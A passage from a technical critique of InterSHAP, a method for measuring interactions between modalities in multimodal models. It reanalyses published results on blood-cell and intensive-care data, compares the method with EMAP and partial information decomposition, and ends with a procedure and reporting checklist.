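The reported 95% interval for the hazard ratio of 1.96 is 1.76 to 2.18, but with 195 deaths, the narrowest interval a comparison of two groups can give is about 1.5 to 2.6. The published precision would require about 1,300 deaths. The interval may be too narrow because the same patients entered the analysis several times, for example once for each training seed. The association may well be real, but it is less certain than the reported interval implies.

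### Finding where interactions occur

A low dataset score can hide a class in which interaction dominates. The blood-cell data of Wenderoth and colleagues cover gene activity (RNA) and proteins in 7,132 cells. The dataset scores were 1.9% for a network that joins the modalities at the start, 1.5% for one that joins them midway and 0.4% for one that joins them just before the output. For the first network, they also averaged the parts by predicted class. The shares in the last column are calculated from those averages.

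| Predicted class | Cells of this type | Base value | RNA | Proteins | Interaction | Output | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erythrocyte progenitor | 3,551 | 0.513 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.998 | 0% |
| Neutrophil progenitor | 3,121 | 0.444 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.994 | 2% |
| Monocyte progenitor | 363 | 0.036 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.966 | 13% |
| B-cell progenitor | 97 | 0.007 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.529 | 87% |

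In every row, the parts and the base value add up to the output, within rounding. Weighting the rows by their base values, which roughly indicate how often the model predicts each class, gives 2.3%, close to the reported dataset score of 1.9%. B-cell progenitors get so little weight that the dataset score would hardly change if they had no interaction.

Wenderoth and colleagues conclude that predictions for the smaller classes depend largely on interactions. This is true for B-cell progenitors but not for monocyte progenitors, for which RNA contributes five times as much as the interaction and the proteins also contribute more than the interaction. The claim about small classes is therefore supported by only one class, and by few cells. If the average probability of "B-cell progenitor" is 0.007 overall and 0.529 among cells with that prediction, those cells make up at most 1.3% of the data,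 or about 14 of the 1,070 cells in the test set.

The interaction of 0.45 may also come from the probability scale. A rare class starts with a very low probability, and evidence from one modality may not raise it much. An example is a hypothetical model that only adds log-odds, applied to a dataset where 1.2% of cells are B-cell progenitors and all other cells are alike.

| RNA from | Proteins from | Log-odds of "B-cell progenitor" | Probability |
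|---|---|---|---|
| B-cell progenitor | B-cell progenitor | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| B-cell progenitor | Other cell | −2.7 | 0.063 |
| Other cell | B-cell progenitor | −4.5 | 0.011 |
| Other cell | Other cell | −7.3 | 0.001 |

The log-odds are additive, because exchanging the RNA changes them by 4.6 whatever the proteins are, and exchanging the proteins changes them by 2.8 whatever the RNA is. Marginal masking on the probability scale still gives the published figures for B-cell progenitors: a base value of 0.007, main effects of 0.06 and 0.01, and an interaction value of 0.45. So the breakdown is good evidence that this network needs both modalities to reach a probability above one half, but it doesn't show whether the network learned a joint pattern or just added two pieces of evidence. Repeating the breakdown on log-odds would distinguish the two.

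To calculate a subgroup score, the analyst averages the signed parts within the group and then divides. The background should come from the whole dataset. A background taken from the group would make the signed score of a predicted class 50% or undefined for every model, as with any fixed output. The interval should come from resampling both the group's data points and the background rows. The analyst also needs to choose groups in advance, since a search through many small groups will turn up a few with high scores.

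Subgroups would also help with MIMIC-III, the second medical dataset in the InterSHAP paper, which covers 36,212 intensive-care patients. One modality consists of five fixed facts, such as age, and the other consists of 12 measurements taken hourly for a day. Wenderoth and colleagues scored a baseline network and a more elaborate one, MVAE, on two tasks.

| Task | Baseline | MVAE |
|---|---|---|
| Does the patient have a diagnosis from a given group? | 1.2 ± 0.2% | 6.8 ± 1.3% |
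| When will the patient die? (six time ranges) | 11.0 ± 0.5% | 12.3 ± 2.8% |

The caption to their results says the baseline has more interaction, which contradicts the numbers and the main text. The difference between the models is clear for diagnosis but indistinguishable from noise for mortality. The mortality scores are also doubtful because the two models have a macro-F1 of 15.5 and 15.7, close to the 14.4 they would get by always guessing the most common time range, which covers 76% of patients. The models may therefore predict that range for almost everyone, which would make the signed dataset score unreliable. Counting the predictions for each time range and scoring the ranges separately would show whether the 11 to 12% describes most patients or a few unusual ones.

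MultiSHAP, Wang and Wang's method, scores interactions between patches and words, so it can show where within a single data point an interaction occurs. Scores for whole modalities cannot show this, but a score for two whole modalities is less noisy than each patch-and-word score.

### When another measure fits better

InterSHAP measures how a model behaves, whether or not the behaviour is useful. If the question is whether interactions improve accuracy, EMAP is more direct. Hessel and Lee introduced it in 2020 for models with two modalities. For each data point, it replaces the model's output with

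$$v(1) + v(2) - B$$

where $B$ is the average output over all combinations of a first and a second modality in the dataset. The result is the additive part of the model. The analyst then compares its accuracy, or another measure of performance, with that of the full model. This requires labels and gives one number for the dataset.

In tests by Wenderoth and colleagues, removing the interactions lowered macro-F1 by 49.1 points for the exclusive-or function but by only 0.6 points for a network trained on random labels. InterSHAP nevertheless attributed 57.8% of that network's behaviour to interaction. Both results for the network are reasonable, because it combined its inputs but gained almost nothing from doing so. An analyst deciding whether a simpler, additive model would do the job needs the change in macro-F1.

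On the blood cells, EMAP measured no loss in performance. Wenderoth and colleagues attribute this to the classes with strong interactions being too rare to affect performance much. But they used macro-F1, which weights rare and common classes equally. If EMAP had used probabilities, the additive part would give a typical B-cell progenitor a probability of only about 0.08 for its own class. It would then assign most of these cells to other classes, and macro-F1 should fall noticeably. The zero loss makes more sense if EMAP used the raw class scores and the network is close to additive on that scale, as in the invented model above. The public code should show which scale was used.

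Partial information decomposition, or PID, is about information in the data. It splits what two modalities $X_1$ and $X_2$ reveal about a target $Y$ into redundant information $R$, which either modality provides, unique information $U_1$ and $U_2$, and synergy $S$, which only the combination provides. With $I$ for mutual information, the parts satisfy

$$\begin{aligned}
I(X_1;Y) &= R + U_1\\
I(X_2;Y) &= R + U_2\\
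I(X_1,X_2;Y) &= R + U_1 + U_2 + S
\end{aligned}$$

Under exclusive-or with fair bits, each modality alone gives zero bits about the target and the two together give one bit, so all the information is synergy. If both modalities carry the same bit and that bit is the target, all the information is redundancy. PID can report redundancy and synergy separately, whereas a single interaction value gives only their balance. However, PID has three equations for four unknowns, so every version needs an extra definition, and the answer can depend on which one is used.

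PID suits an analyst deciding whether it is worth collecting matched data or building a model that can combine modalities. Its estimates are hard to read as absolute amounts. In the same synthetic tests, the estimated synergy was 0.39 for exclusive-or, whose true value is 1 bit (0.69 in natural units), and 0.48 for the network trained on random labels. Neither number is a percentage, and such estimates are probably only good enough to rank similar datasets.

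To choose which modalities to collect for a new patient, the method of Chandy and colleagues ranks them by the upper end of each one's interval and keeps at most a chosen number. Its guarantee for classification assumes that the modalities are nearly independent, both overall and among data points with the same label. The guarantee is weakest when synergy is strongest, as in exclusive-or, which violates the second assumption because one bit determines the other once the label is known.

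### Procedure and reporting list

1. Write down the question and choose the score from it. For subgroups, also list the groups.
2. Choose the output, preferably log-odds, raw class scores or log-risk for a test of whether the model does more than add up evidence. Keep the same class for every coalition.
3. Choose two or three plausible masks and a background set before looking at any scores.
4. Run the sum check, then score an additive model and an exclusive-or model with the same code.
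5. Run a pilot with paired draws on a few data points, and add draws until the shares stop drifting in one direction.
6. Calculate all four coalition values for every data point and save them. Every formula in use can be recalculated from these values without running the model again.
7. For a dataset score, count how many data points fall into each predicted class. If nearly all fall into one, use the absolute formula or explain a different output.
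8. Calculate the score with an interval. To compare training methods, repeat the training with several seeds and use the same background rows for every model.
9. Repeat the calculation with the other masks. Report the range, and for a comparison, whether the order of the models changed.

The report should then include enough detail for someone else to get the same number.

| Item | What to state |
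|---|---|
| Output | The class or quantity explained, and whether it is a probability, log-odds, a raw score or log-risk |
| Mask | What replaced the hidden inputs, and whether the replacement happened in the raw data or in a later layer |
| Background | Which rows supplied the replacements, how many there were, and whether all data points shared them |
| Draws | The number per coalition, and whether the coalitions used the same rows |
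| Base value | Its size, and how it was calculated when both modalities were masked |
| Formula | Signed, absolute or average per-sample, and whether the interaction value is counted in full |
| Interval | Its width, and whether it covers replacement draws, data points, training seeds or several of these |
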